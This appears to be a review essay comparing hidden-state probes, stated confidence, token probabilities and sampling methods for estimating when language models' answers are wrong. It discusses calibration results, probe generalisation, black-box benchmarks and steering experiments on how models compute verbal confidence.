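The probe was better calibrated than stated confidence in all three models. For the forecaster, it remained better calibrated on two sets of questions from outside the training distribution. Its calibration error was 0.064 on sports questions, compared with 0.089 for stated confidence, and 0.140 on questions from Al Jazeera's news coverage, compared with 0.178. On the Al Jazeera questions, stated confidence also lost most of its power to rank answers, with an AUROC of 0.587.

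Some of the GLM models' reasoning already contained a draft answer or a probability, which the probe could have picked up. Excluding those cases, the probe's AUROC advantage was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air and 0.055 for GLM-4.7-Flash, where the margin of error included zero.

Sarfati and colleagues conclude that "overconfidence is less a failure of self-knowledge than of self-report", but one of their results fits less neatly with a wide gap between the two. Although the probe's estimate and the stated probability differed in level, they responded to evidence in similar ways. When the researchers removed a news article from the prompt or inserted a misleading one, the two measures moved in the same direction 84% of the time, and the sizes of their shifts had a Spearman correlation of 0.57.

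### The advantage of seeing the answer key

Researchers train a probe on questions whose answers they have already marked. They usually don't use those labels to adjust the model's stated confidence, so part of the probe's advantage may come from the labels. For example, when the forecaster stated a probability of about 0.93, it was right 70% of the time, and at about 0.75 it was right 44% of the time. Anyone with the probe's training labels could have replaced 0.93 with 0.70 and 0.75 with 0.44. This needs no access to activations, and it would remove much of the calibration error without changing the ranking.

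The forecaster's stated confidence ranked its answers as well as the probe did, so the drop in calibration error from 0.093 to 0.044 shows that the probe's numbers were on a better scale. It isn't evidence that the activations held more information about which forecasts were right.

Few of these comparisons recalibrate stated confidence before comparing it with probes. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (2026) recalibrated its scores with Platt scaling, which fits a logistic curve from scores to outcomes and keeps their order. Four confidence scores computed from the model's outputs had Brier scores between 0.222 and 0.663 before scaling, and between 0.187 and 0.198 afterwards. A linear probe scored 0.184 and a small neural network probe 0.196, so the probes had almost no advantage left.

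Sarfati and colleagues made a similar check on mathematics. They trained Qwen3-8B to state calibrated confidence, then tested it on competition problems harder than those in the probe's training set. After recalibration, the model's stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.125, slightly lower than the probe's 0.143.

However, the probe also produced a better ranking, which recalibration can't explain. Its AUROC on the same problems was 0.929, compared with 0.865 for the best alternative, the average token probability of the whole response. For Qwen3-8B without the extra training, the figures were 0.894 and 0.752. Together with the GLM-4.5-Air results, these are the study's strongest support for the view that activations contain information that the output lacks. A stricter test would compare the probe with a text classifier trained on the same labels, because even word counts can predict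 some errors.

Another way to answer the objection is to use an internal measure that needs no labels. Ferdous (2026), in *Small Vision-Language Models Know When They Are Wrong But Cannot Say So*, showed photographs of food to Qwen2-VL 2B and asked it to choose among four names. The model stated a confidence of about 0.9 whether the image was clean, blurred or nearly black. On clean images, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.49, while average token probability had an AUROC of 0.92. But the model got 99 of the 100 clean images right, so both AUROCs depend on how each measure ranked the single wrong answer.

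The images with strong glare offer a better test because the model made 13 errors on them. On these images, the AUROC was 0.69 for stated confidence and 0.91 for token probability. On the darkest images, where accuracy fell to 22%, neither measure was very useful (0.68 and 0.62). Ferdous adds that the constant 0.9 may partly reflect the wording of the prompt.

A probe may add little if token probability already carries the missing information. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) traced where a verdict is lost between the activations and the text. They gave Qwen3-0.6B 1,200 logical conclusions, half of them invalid, and asked whether each followed from its premises. The model answered "YES" every time, but a probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.964, even on argument structures absent from the probe's training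 data.

The gap between the model's scores for "YES" and "NO" in its output layer, however, separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.887, without any training. The score for "YES" was always higher, but the gap was smaller when the conclusion was invalid. Requiring a larger gap before accepting a "YES" raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. Villuri and colleagues knew that half of the conclusions were valid, so they could set this threshold at the median gap without any labels.

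The probe's lead over the output layer shrank from 0.076 in the 0.6-billion-parameter model to 0.008 in the 8-billion-parameter one. In this task, the small model held far more information than its answers showed, but its token probabilities exposed most of it. *Inside-Out* found a much larger gap on factual questions, where a model must recall an answer instead of judging one, so the result may not apply there. Villuri and colleagues' tests are also synthetic, with one-word answers, which makes the output layer unusually easy to interpret.

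### Why perpendicular probes can agree

Two probes can have perpendicular weights and still make similar predictions, so Miao and Ungar's cosine may not be the different sort of evidence, about how the model is organized, that it seems to be. Suppose the activations include two features, a and b, which each have a variance of 1 across questions and have a correlation of 0.8 with each other. One probe reads only a, so its weights are (1, 0). The other reads only b, so its weights are (0, 1). The cosine between the weights is 0, but the probes' outputs are a and b, which have a correlation of 0.8.

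The cosine misses this because it compares the weights and ignores how the features vary together. For probes with weights u and v, the correlation between the outputs is

uᵀΣv / √(uᵀΣu × vᵀΣv),

where Σ is the covariance matrix of the activations. This equals the ordinary cosine if the features are uncorrelated and have equal variances. Otherwise the two can differ in either direction. With the same two features, weights of (1, 0) and (−0.8, 1) have a cosine of −0.62, although the outputs have a correlation of zero. A strongly negative cosine, such as the one under the joint prompt, therefore doesn't prove that two signals oppose each other.

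Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, used ordinary cosine and Mahalanobis cosine, which includes the covariance matrix, to predict how well a probe trained on one task would do on another. They tested Llama 3.3 70B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. Mahalanobis cosine explained at least 93% of the variation in performance in every setting, while ordinary cosine explained as little as 6% in one.

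*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) gives the likely reason. Activations in its data had 8,192 dimensions but varied mainly along fewer than 100 of them. In the remaining dimensions, a probe's weights are mostly noise, which can hide a real alignment. Random directions in spaces this large also have cosines close to zero. In Qwen2.5 7B, whose activations have 3,584 dimensions, the cosine between two random directions is typically about 0.02 in size. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) proves that the direction that represents a feature can be almost perpendicular to the direction that reads it.

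Miao and Ungar anticipated part of this objection. They extracted ten directions for each quantity by repeatedly fitting a probe and removing its direction from the activations. In the two-feature example, this procedure would expose the overlap. After feature a was removed, a new accuracy probe would use b, and removing b as well would disable the confidence probe.

After Miao and Ungar removed the ten accuracy directions, linear probes could no longer predict accuracy, but the confidence probe kept 96% to 99% of its explained variance. When they removed the confidence directions instead, the accuracy probe kept 72% to 96%. They also searched for the combinations of the two sets of directions whose outputs correlated most, and the highest correlation at any layer was 0.40. These results are much better evidence of weak overlap between the two signals than the cosine is.

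The weak overlap between probes for a model's accuracy and probes for its stated confidence may restate the model's miscalibration in geometric terms without explaining it. A good probe's output follows whatever the probe was built to predict. If a model's stated confidence barely correlates with its accuracy across questions, the outputs of the two probes will barely correlate either, wherever the model stores the information.

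*How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) reports an even smaller cosine, 0.007, between a probe for the model's verdict on its answer and a probe for how reliably it retrieves the fact. That figure has the same weakness, but a separate test in the paper avoids it. Stated confidence, the model's verdict, token probability and repeated sampling together predicted correctness with an AUROC of 0.915, and adding the verdict probe's output raised it to 0.934. The activations therefore contained a little information that the other measures together did not supply.

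### Information that a model holds but may not use

Suppose a model correctly answers nine in ten questions about capital cities but only one in ten about minor film actors. Its activations will differ between the two topics, so a probe trained on correctness labels will learn that one topic predicts right answers and the other wrong ones, and it will rank new answers well. But the probe learned the link between topic and error from the researchers' labels, and the model itself may contain no record of its failures with actors.

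If a probe detects a model's self-knowledge, it should predict that model's errors better from the model's own activations than from another model's. *Masked by Consensus* (Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues, 2026) tested this with Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. On full test sets, another model's activations generally worked about as well. The models were right and wrong on mostly the same questions (about 80% of factual ones and 75% of mathematical ones), so signs of difficulty in one model also predicted errors in another.

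Ashuach and colleagues then looked only at questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. A model's own activations now had a small but consistent advantage of about 5% on factual questions, but none on mathematics. *Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) used fine-tuned models as the predictors and found no sign of self-knowledge in larger models. Qwen2.5 72B was better than Llama 3 70B at predicting whether Llama 3 70B would be right. Most of what a correctness probe detects therefore seems to be information about the question that other models also have, with a modest amount private to the model on factual questions.

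A probe may also track the model's judgement of its answer rather than whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, asked four models of 7 to 14 billion parameters whether they believed their own answers, and measured the probabilities of "Yes" and "No". Lu selected the cases where this judgement was confident and wrong. An accurate correctness probe should rank right answers the model rejects above wrong answers it endorses. Probes usually did the opposite. When Lu built a probe direction from correctness labels alone and tested it on a different subject, it followed the model's judgement in all eight comparisons.

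Lu's cases are a selected minority, and on ordinary questions the model's judgement usually matches the truth. But the finding narrows the claim that models know more than they say. If a probe mostly recovers what the model would answer to a yes-or-no question, then asking that question would reveal the hidden information. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) also supports a narrower claim. In two families of reasoning models of up to 14 billion parameters, a probe was far better calibrated than stated confidence, but it failed to detect wrong answers that a model gave consistently. Repeated sampling also misses these errors, so hidden knowledge would be most useful for detecting them.

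A model's later layers may not use information even when it does concern the model's own answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) and *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warn that a probe's success can't rule this out. To find out, researchers have to intervene on the activations. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) proposed removing a piece of information from them and checking whether the model's behaviour changes.

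Miao and Ungar intervened on the direction for stated confidence. Adding different amounts of it moved Llama 3.1 8B's average stated confidence on MATH from 18% to 86%, so the model uses that direction, or something close to it, when it writes its rating. They report no such test for the accuracy direction. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) tested whether confidence affects a model's choices, and found that activations before the answer predicted correctness only weakly (AUROC 0.59).

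Defenders of the view can accept much of this. Miao and Ungar claim that the model fails to use its accuracy signal when it reports its confidence, so evidence that the signal goes unused is consistent with their claim. Sarfati and colleagues want a tool for checking forecasts, which needs only information that someone can decode. Proposals to steer a model's stated confidence towards the probe's estimate, or to train the model to state that estimate, also need only decodable information.

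Probes have a mixed record on questions unlike those they were trained on, which is the important test for these purposes. The forecasting probe's calibration error rose from 0.044 to 0.140 on the Al Jazeera questions, though it still beat stated confidence. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, a probe trained on factual questions could still rank answers to mathematics problems, but its probabilities were miscalibrated. Recalibrating them would require new labels, as it would for a model's stated confidence.

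## The case that behaviour is enough

Outside evaluators of a commercial model usually have only the text it writes, so they can't train a hidden-state probe. Several research groups argue that well-chosen measures computed from text detect wrong answers about as well as internal measures do, and sometimes better. Their case rests partly on this limited access and partly on comparisons of the two kinds of measure on the same questions.

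### Which models return token probabilities

A company could share token probabilities without releasing a model's weights, but the leading companies now share few. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility (beta)*, a guide to calling Claude models through OpenAI's software tools, stated in 2025 that the interface ignored requests for token probabilities. A 2026 Chinese version, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the field for them as always empty.

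OpenAI provided token probabilities for GPT-4o, which Chauhan used, but restricts them for models that reason before answering. A thread on its user forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, quotes the error message that users of GPT-5 models can expect: "logprobs are not supported with reasoning models". (Logprobs are the logarithms of token probabilities.) In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting logprobs from GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 with reasoning switched off. According to OpenAI's migration guide, *gpt 5.6*, GPT-5.6 still has that setting, but according to OpenAI's *model guidance*, GPT-6.1 Sol does not. If the restriction on reasoning models still applies, GPT-6.1 Sol can't return token probabilities at all.

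Access to token probabilities from Google's Gemini models has depended on the interface. Chauhan obtained them for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface did not yet support them, according to a 2025 forum reply to Jiri_Podivin in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*.

For a reasoning model, the probabilities of the final answer would be of limited use anyway, because the reasoning has usually already determined the answer. This leaves outside evaluators with stated confidence and repeated sampling. People who study open-weight models can compute every measure, so for them the case for behavioural measures depends on how well those measures perform.

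### Early tests on closed models

In *Just Ask for Calibration*, Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) asked GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Claude 1, Claude 2 and Llama 2 70B Chat factual questions and compared each model's stated confidence with what they called its conditional probability for the answer. For GPT-4 on TriviaQA, stated confidence had a calibration error of 0.024, compared with 0.078 for the conditional probability. On SciQ, a set of science exam questions, they asked GPT-4 for four guesses with a probability for each, and stated confidence had an error of 0.056, compared with 0.219 for the conditional probability.

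This result in effect compares two black-box measures, stated confidence and sampling agreement, so it doesn't show a black-box measure beating a white-box one. Many of the companies didn't provide token probabilities, so Tian and colleagues estimated the conditional probability by sampling ten answers and counting how many matched the most common one. Stated confidence was also better mainly in calibration. When they ranked TriviaQA answers by confidence, sampling did better than a single stated number for GPT-4, Claude 1 and Llama 2, and worse for GPT-3.5 and Claude 2.

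*Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?* (Xiong, Hu and colleagues, 2023) found a larger advantage for sampling. The models mostly stated confidence between 80% and 100%, usually in multiples of five. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school arithmetic problems, GPT-4 reasoned step by step and then gave 100% confidence on every question. It got 93.6% of them right, so its calibration error was only 0.064, but the scores were no help in finding the wrong answers.

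For GPT-3.5 on the same problems, stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.548, while agreement among five sampled answers had one of 0.927. Averaged over five datasets, the AUROC was 0.564 for stated confidence and 0.730 for agreement. The gain varied a good deal by task and was only 0.01 on StrategyQA, whose yes-or-no questions require several facts.

Xiong and colleagues also tried three white-box methods and described their lead over black-box methods as narrow, citing an AUROC of 0.605 against 0.522 as an example. This comparison is weak support for relying on behaviour, because both scores are poor and 0.522 is barely better than guessing.

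### A pre-registered comparison

Ghosh and colleagues provide more direct evidence, because they applied stated confidence, sampling agreement and a hidden-state probe to the same questions. They tested five Qwen2.5 models, four instruction-tuned (0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters) and one base (7 billion). Each model answered six sets of 500 questions. Three sets tested recall: PopQA questions about well-known subjects, PopQA questions about obscure ones, and deliberately difficult short factual questions from SimpleQA. The other three tested reasoning, with problems from GSM8K, easy MATH and hard MATH. The researchers committed to their hypotheses and pass criteria before running the tests.

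All three measures were available for 842 test questions, which came from ten of the thirty combinations of model and question set. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly.

| Measure | Brier score | Resolution | ECE (10 bins) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling agreement | 0.1465 | 0.0637 | 0.068 |
| Hidden-state probe | 0.1524 | 0.0515 | 0.034 |
| Stated confidence | 0.1713 | 0.0316 | 0.033 |

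Giving every answer a 28% chance of being right would have scored 0.202. Sampling agreement improved on that by 0.056, the probe by 0.050 and stated confidence by 0.031. Sampling agreement had the worst calibration error of the three, but its resolution was twice that of stated confidence, which more than offset that error.

The researchers recalibrated stated confidence separately for each combination of model and question set, and in nine of the ten combinations the recalibrated confidence never exceeded 0.5. Its calibration error was low because it stayed this close to the average. Some of its resolution probably comes from the recalibration, which gives higher scores to easier question sets regardless of the confidence the model states in an individual answer.

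Sampling does better on these Brier scores, but the pre-registered prediction was about calibration error, and it failed. Ghosh and colleagues expected sampling agreement to be best calibrated, the probe second and stated confidence worst. On the full test data, the errors were 0.043 for sampling, 0.037 for the probe and 0.036 for stated confidence, and the difference between best and worst was within the margin of error. Ghosh and colleagues give no margin of error for the differences in Brier score, so the probe's deficit of 0.006 could be due to chance.

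Two other hypotheses added little. One was that features of the questions would explain where stated confidence differed from the other measures, but no such pattern held across models and question sets. The researchers couldn't test the other, about differences between the base and instruction-tuned models, because the base model used essentially only two of the five confidence labels, "certain" and "no idea".

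### How much the words of the question reveal

Ghosh and colleagues checked how much of the probe's success required a model by training a second classifier on the same labels using only the words of each question, with less weight on words that appear in many questions. They compared the two classifiers at the first layer where the probe became informative, meaning its AUROC was at least 0.65 there and at the next depth tested. On average, the probe became informative 7% of the way through the layers for recall questions and 28% of the way for reasoning problems. The pre-registered test used only five depths and passed narrowly. The averages come from a follow-up with 21 depths, which the researchers designed after seeing the first results. GSM8K accounts for much of the gap between recall and reasoning.

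At that first informative layer, the probe failed to beat the word-based classifier in 12 of 24 combinations of model and question set, and tied with it in one more. Nine of the 12 failures were among the 11 combinations that tested recall. The probe's early success on recall questions is therefore not evidence that the model already represented whether it could retrieve the fact. PopQA's questions follow templates, so a few words identify the type of fact, and some types are harder than others.

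The probe did better at deeper layers. At its best layer, it beat the word-based classifier in all 24 combinations, but Ghosh and colleagues guaranteed this by keeping only combinations in which the probe won at some layer. The size of its lead is more informative, averaging about 0.07 in AUROC on recall questions and 0.15 on reasoning problems, although taking the best of 21 layers on the same questions exaggerates both figures. Even so, the 7-billion-parameter base model's results on GSM8K are hard to explain by wording, because the probe reached 0.745 while the word-based classifier did no better than chance, at 0.495.

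### What the probe learned, and what sampling costs

Defenders of internal measures can object that the comparison was unfair to the probe. Ghosh and colleagues trained it to predict the spread of sampled answers, not correctness, so we would expect it to do slightly worse than sampling itself. Its Brier score was within 0.006 of sampling's, which is a good result for a method that needs only one pass over the prompt, before the model has written anything. The study doesn't show how a probe trained on correctness, like those of Miao and Ungar or Sarfati and colleagues, would have compared.

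Sampling also took about ten times as much compute. An evaluator with a few thousand test questions can often manage that, but a company that must score every reply to its users may not be able to, particularly if each sample includes a long chain of reasoning. Fewer samples may be enough. Xiong and colleagues tried up to 13 and found that each extra sample helped less than the one before. If the model's weights are available, a company could still prefer a slightly worse probe that adds almost no compute to each reply.

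Even when sampling scores well on average, it misses errors that a model repeats each time. All five models belong to one family and have at most 7 billion parameters, so the ranking of the three measures may not hold for larger models.

### Stated confidence changes with the format

"Behaviour" includes both sampling and self-report, and in the Qwen2.5 models only sampling did well. Ghosh and colleagues used three formats: a number from 0 to 100, a verbal label, and the choice to answer or pass. If each format measured the same underlying confidence, the three should rank questions in roughly the same order. The researchers set a Spearman correlation of 0.60 as the minimum, and every pair fell far short:

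- number and label: 0.126
- number and choice to answer: −0.069
- label and choice to answer: 0.247

Saturation explains part of this, because 13,121 of the 15,000 numerical replies were 90 or higher, which leaves little variation to correlate with anything else. But the numerical scale can't explain the low correlation between the labels and the choice to answer, since neither uses it.

The models' choices also conflicted with their stated confidence. When given the option, they skipped 26.8% of the questions on which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more. Answering raises the expected score at any confidence above two-thirds, so either the stated numbers weren't probabilities of being right, or the models weren't trying to maximize their scores. In both cases, an evaluator who used only one format could reach a different conclusion from one who used another.

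### Twenty-four black-box measures

Stated confidence can work much better when the prompt makes a model consider alternatives. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, compared 24 methods on Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-30B, DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5-mini. In one method, verbalized probability distribution, the model gives several candidate answers and a "none of the above" option, with probabilities that sum to 1. It might assign 0.62 to Paris, 0.18 to London, 0.05 to Berlin and 0.15 to none of them.

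Wang and Zhang ran the methods on three sets of questions with free-form answers: TriviaQA, HotpotQA (which requires combining facts) and CoQA. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the four models and three sets.

| Method | Replies per question | Average AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| One stated confidence after reasoning | 1 | 0.722 |
| Probabilities over several candidates | 1 | 0.771 |
| Semantic entropy | 5 | 0.761 |
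| Best measure based only on sampled answers | 5 | 0.783 |
| Probabilities over several candidates, averaged | 5 | 0.825 |

On average, a single reply giving probabilities for several candidate answers thus did about as well as semantic entropy, which needed roughly five times as many replies. Results varied widely between models, however. On TriviaQA, the single reply had an AUROC of 0.833 for GPT-5-mini, compared with 0.708 for semantic entropy, while for Qwen3-30B semantic entropy was better, at 0.824 compared with 0.701. The poor results for self-report in the small Qwen2.5 models may therefore be partly due to the models and prompts that Ghosh and colleagues chose.

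No method was best on every dataset. On TriviaQA, the averaged probabilities over several candidates did best overall. On HotpotQA, SteerConf gave the best ranking. It asks for confidence under prompts that encourage more or less caution, then combines the stated confidences with measures of how stable the confidences and answers are. On CoQA, DiNCo gave the best ranking. It lowers an answer's stated confidence if the model also gives high confidence to incompatible answers, then averages the result with the agreement among sampled answers.

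The methods' ranking changed again on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA. Semantic entropy's average AUROC fell to 0.692, while T3, which asks the model to explain and compare every option, reached 0.858.

This is a problem for the claim that "well-chosen" behavioural measures are enough. To know which measure suits a given model and task, an evaluator needs marked questions of the same kind, and needing them is one of the main objections to probes. Measures that combine several signals are a reasonable default, since they did well in most settings. But Wang and Zhang tested no white-box measures, so their benchmark can't show whether the best black-box measures perform as well as white-box ones.

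### Sampling against token probability

*Benchmarking Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Large Language Models with LM-Polygraph* (Vashurin, Fadeeva and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison. It tested the base versions of Mistral 7B and Stable LM 2 12B on question answering, mathematics, translation and summarization, and scored each measure by its prediction–rejection ratio.

For both models, the best measure on CoQA and TriviaQA was black-box: it scores how strongly the sampled answers entail each other. Measures of this kind did much worse than token probability on MMLU's multiple-choice questions. When a model can only write one of four letters, ten samples add little because the probabilities of those letters are already known exactly.

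The results show the same contrast when grouped by answer length. For answers of one or two characters, sequence probability scored 0.71 and the entailment measure scored 0.64. The entailment measure scored higher for answers of seven characters or more. For answers of 211 to 1,000 characters, it scored 0.63, while sequence probability fell to 0.26. Variation in wording probably explains part of this drop, but the longer answers also come from different tasks.

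For these two models, an evaluator with only the text would therefore have done better on most longer answers than one using sequence probability. The benchmark also included measures that use activations to check how far an input lies from the training data, and most of them did poorly. It did not include a probe trained to predict correctness, the internal measure with the strongest results elsewhere.

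Which black-box measure worked better also depended on the task. In the instruction-tuned versions of the same models and in GPT-4o-mini, sampling clearly beat stated confidence on CoQA and TriviaQA. On MMLU, stated confidence did better.

### Probes on unfamiliar data

The remaining argument for behaviour is that probes may fail on kinds of questions they weren't trained on. In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained probes to predict whether answers from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B were correct, using activations from a middle layer at the last token of the answer. The probes had AUROCs of 0.72 to 0.84 on new questions from the dataset they were trained on, and 0.52 to 0.73 on other datasets.

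Probes lost more performance when the training and test tasks differed more. For Llama 2 7B on RACE, a reading comprehension test, a probe trained on RACE had an AUROC of 0.746. A probe trained on MMLU's exam questions reached 0.671 on RACE, but one trained on SWAG, a test of common sense, reached only 0.520. Training on both MMLU and SWAG gave 0.684, barely better than MMLU alone. Probes trained on the same datasets transferred better in Mistral 7B, where the SWAG probe reached 0.640 on RACE.

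Ha and Vo tried to improve transfer by giving the probes token probabilities and entropies as well as activations. This improved most results but worsened others. They suggest the probes sometimes gave these extra features too little weight compared with the thousands of activations.

Probes trained on other targets may transfer better, as Kossen and colleagues found with their semantic entropy probes. Sampling has no trained weights that could fail to transfer, but Ha and Vo didn't test it on the same datasets, so their results don't show how much more stable it would have been. An evaluator also needs marked answers to the new kind of question to turn sampling agreement into a probability of being right.

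## The case that models have several kinds of confidence

Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues at Google DeepMind argue that the measures of confidence reflect different signals, whereas the arguments for hidden knowledge and for behaviour treat them as competing estimates of one thing. On their view, token probability reflects how strongly the model favours an answer while writing it, and stated confidence reflects a separate evaluation of the answer after it is written. If they are right, the two should correlate only moderately, however carefully researchers measure them, and a gap between them need not mean that either is faulty.

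### First-order and second-order confidence

The distinction comes from research on how people judge their own decisions. Fleming and Daw (2017), in *Self-Evaluation of Decision-Making*, consider someone who must say whether a stimulus is moving left or right. The person's evidence is a noisy number, X_act, which averages −1 when the stimulus moves left and +1 when it moves right. The person answers "right" if X_act is above zero. Confidence is the probability that this answer is correct, which the person works out from a number called X_conf.

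In a first-order model, X_conf is the same number as X_act. Confidence can never fall below 0.5, because evidence that favoured the other answer would have changed the answer. The person can be unsure but can't conclude that the answer was wrong. In a second-order model, X_conf is a separate reading of the stimulus, with its own noise level and some correlation with X_act. The person can answer "left" and immediately realize that "right" was correct, as people often do in simple laboratory tasks.

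Suppose the stimulus moves right, and X_act and X_conf each have a standard deviation of 1 and independent noise. If X_act is −0.2, the person wrongly answers "left", with first-order confidence of 1 / (1 + e^−0.4) = 0.60. If X_conf is 1.5, it alone gives a 0.05 probability of leftward motion. But the person's answer is also evidence, because they are right 84% of the time, and including it raises second-order confidence in "left" to 0.21.

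The second-order model therefore predicts that people's confidence ratings will distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones better if they give the ratings after answering than before. *Action information contributes to metacognitive decision-making* (2020) reports this result in two experiments. The model also predicts lower confidence overall after answering, but this appeared in only one of the experiments.

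For a language model, token probability is the obvious first-order measure, since the same probabilities determine the answer. Stated confidence could be second-order, because the model gives it after processing its own answer. The distinction between the two is less sharp than in a two-choice task because, when a model chooses among many possible answers, the most likely one may have a probability of only 0.3. Token probability alone can then indicate that the answer is probably wrong.

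### Confidence and the decision to abstain

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* compares how well the two measures predict what a model later does. The researchers ran a four-phase experiment on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek 671B and Qwen 80B, using 1,000 factual questions from SimpleQA with four options each.

In Phase 1, the models had to answer. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option and calibrated it using separate questions. They then showed each model its own answer and asked it to pick one of ten confidence labels, from "No chance" to "Almost certain".

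In Phase 2, the models received the same questions with a fifth option, to abstain, and a warning that some questions might have no correct answer, though every question had one. GPT-4o abstained on 57% of the questions. It was right on 69% of those it answered, compared with 64% of all questions in Phase 1.

The table shows how well the Phase 1 measures predicted correctness and then abstention in Phase 2. The abstention columns give a pseudo-R², which is 0 if the predictors add nothing to the overall abstention rate and 1 if they predict every decision perfectly. These figures also include controls for question difficulty and content.

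| Model | Correctness AUROC, token | Correctness AUROC, stated | Correlation of the two | Abstention, token | Abstention, stated | Abstention, both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.631 | 0.533 | 0.37 | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.207 |
| GPT-4o | 0.746 | 0.546 | 0.32 | 0.153 | 0.148 | 0.215 |
| DeepSeek 671B | 0.681 | 0.559 | 0.41 | 0.191 | 0.147 | 0.233 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.703 | 0.604 | 0.43 | 0.121 | 0.125 | 0.155 |

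Stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones in every model. It still predicted abstention about as well as token probability in three of the four models, and using both measures predicted it better than using either alone. Recalibrating the stated labels did not change this.

Phase 3 used steering to test whether confidence has a causal effect on abstention in Gemma 3 27B, the only model whose activations the researchers used. They took 25 questions on which the model gave its best answer a much higher probability than abstaining, and 25 on which the two probabilities were close. They used the difference between the two groups' average activations as a direction, which they added at the last token of the prompt on 500 other questions. Without steering, the model abstained on about 28% of questions. The strongest steering towards low confidence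 raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest steering towards high confidence reduced it to 7.0%.

The swing is large, but it is weaker evidence about confidence than its size suggests, because the researchers built the direction partly from the probability of abstaining and added it at the position from which the model computes its choice. A further analysis attributed 67% of the effect to a shift of probability from the abstain option to the answers. But the model always took the most likely option, so that shift is nearly the same as the decision to answer. Phase 3 also used only token probability, so it does not test whether stated confidence is a separate signal.

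In Phase 4, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence was below a threshold that varied from 0% to 100%. The models abstained more as the threshold rose, but they did not apply it literally. When GPT-4o's token probability was 80%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer at a threshold of only 46%. Both measures again predicted abstention independently, although stated confidence added almost nothing in DeepSeek (0.002).

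The researchers also recorded Gemma's activations in Phase 1 at the last token before its answer. A linear regression on these activations explained 39% of the variance in stated confidence and 58% of the variance in token probability. The two predictions were largely independent. The activations explained 27 percentage points more of the variance in stated confidence than token probability did alone, and 45 points more of the variance in token probability than stated confidence did.

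The result for stated confidence is more informative, because the model computes token probability directly from these activations but gave its rating later, in response to a separate prompt. The activations still helped predict abstention after the researchers accounted for both measures (AUROC 0.77), so the two measures together miss much of what leads the model to abstain. The researchers describe their results as consistent with second-order confidence but not as proof of it.

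### How a model produces its stated confidence

A model might work out its confidence only when asked, or it might do so while processing the answer and retrieve the result later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tested these possibilities, mainly in Gemma 3 27B on TriviaQA. The prompt gave a question, the model's own answer, a line break, and instructions for rating confidence. It ended with a colon, after which the model wrote its rating.

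The line break matters because a token's activations depend only on the text up to that point. At the line break, the model has processed the answer but not the request for a rating. If changing the activations there changes the rating in the right direction, the model must already have computed something about its confidence. The researchers ran four main tests:

- **Steering.** Adding a high- or low-confidence direction at the line break raised or lowered the rating, most strongly in layers 21–25. At the final colon, steering worked best later, in layers 30–35. It had no effect at the token just after the line break.
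- **Patching.** Replacing the answer's tokens with averages cut the rating to the lowest label. Restoring the original activations at the line break, in a single layer, brought back part of the original confidence.
- **Swapping.** Moving line-break activations from a low-confidence question into a high-confidence one lowered the rating, and the reverse swap raised it. Swaps between questions with similar confidence had much less effect.
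- **Attention blocking.** With a shorter prompt, stopping the final colon from reading the line break changed about 21% of ratings. Stopping it from reading the question and answer directly changed about 10%, no more than a control.

The swap is the best evidence that the line break carries confidence, because it leaves the recipient question and its answer unchanged. The effects appear at the line break several layers before they appear at the colon, which supports the idea that the model stores confidence there and retrieves it later. The researchers found the same role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and, in most of the tests, in the reasoning model Magistral Small 24B.

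But the line break is not the only route. Blocking the colon's access to the line break had no effect with the original, longer prompt, perhaps because the information had already passed through the instructions in between. Steering at the last token of the answer also worked. Kumaran and colleagues consider storage and retrieval the dominant mechanism but not the only one.

They then asked what the stored signal contains. Activations at the line break explained 38% of the variance in stated confidence, compared with 10% for six statistics based on the answer's token probabilities. Stated confidence is therefore not a simple report of those probabilities. But the comparison favours the activations, which give a trained regression thousands of inputs. Token probabilities also depend on wording, so stated confidence could be weakly related to them and still strongly related to how sure the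 model is of the fact.

### Why the position before the answer matters in one study

In the open-question study, steering, patching and disrupting activations just before the answer had no effect on stated confidence. In the multiple-choice study, steering just before the answer could more than double the abstention rate or cut it by three-quarters. These results may not contradict each other, because the experiments differ in two ways.

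One difference is that a model answering a multiple-choice question has already processed every candidate, so it can compare them and assess the one it will choose before it answers. Activations at the end of the question, before the options, predicted neither measure, which supports this explanation. With an open question, the activations before the answer determine only its first token, and the model can't assess the complete answer until it has generated it.

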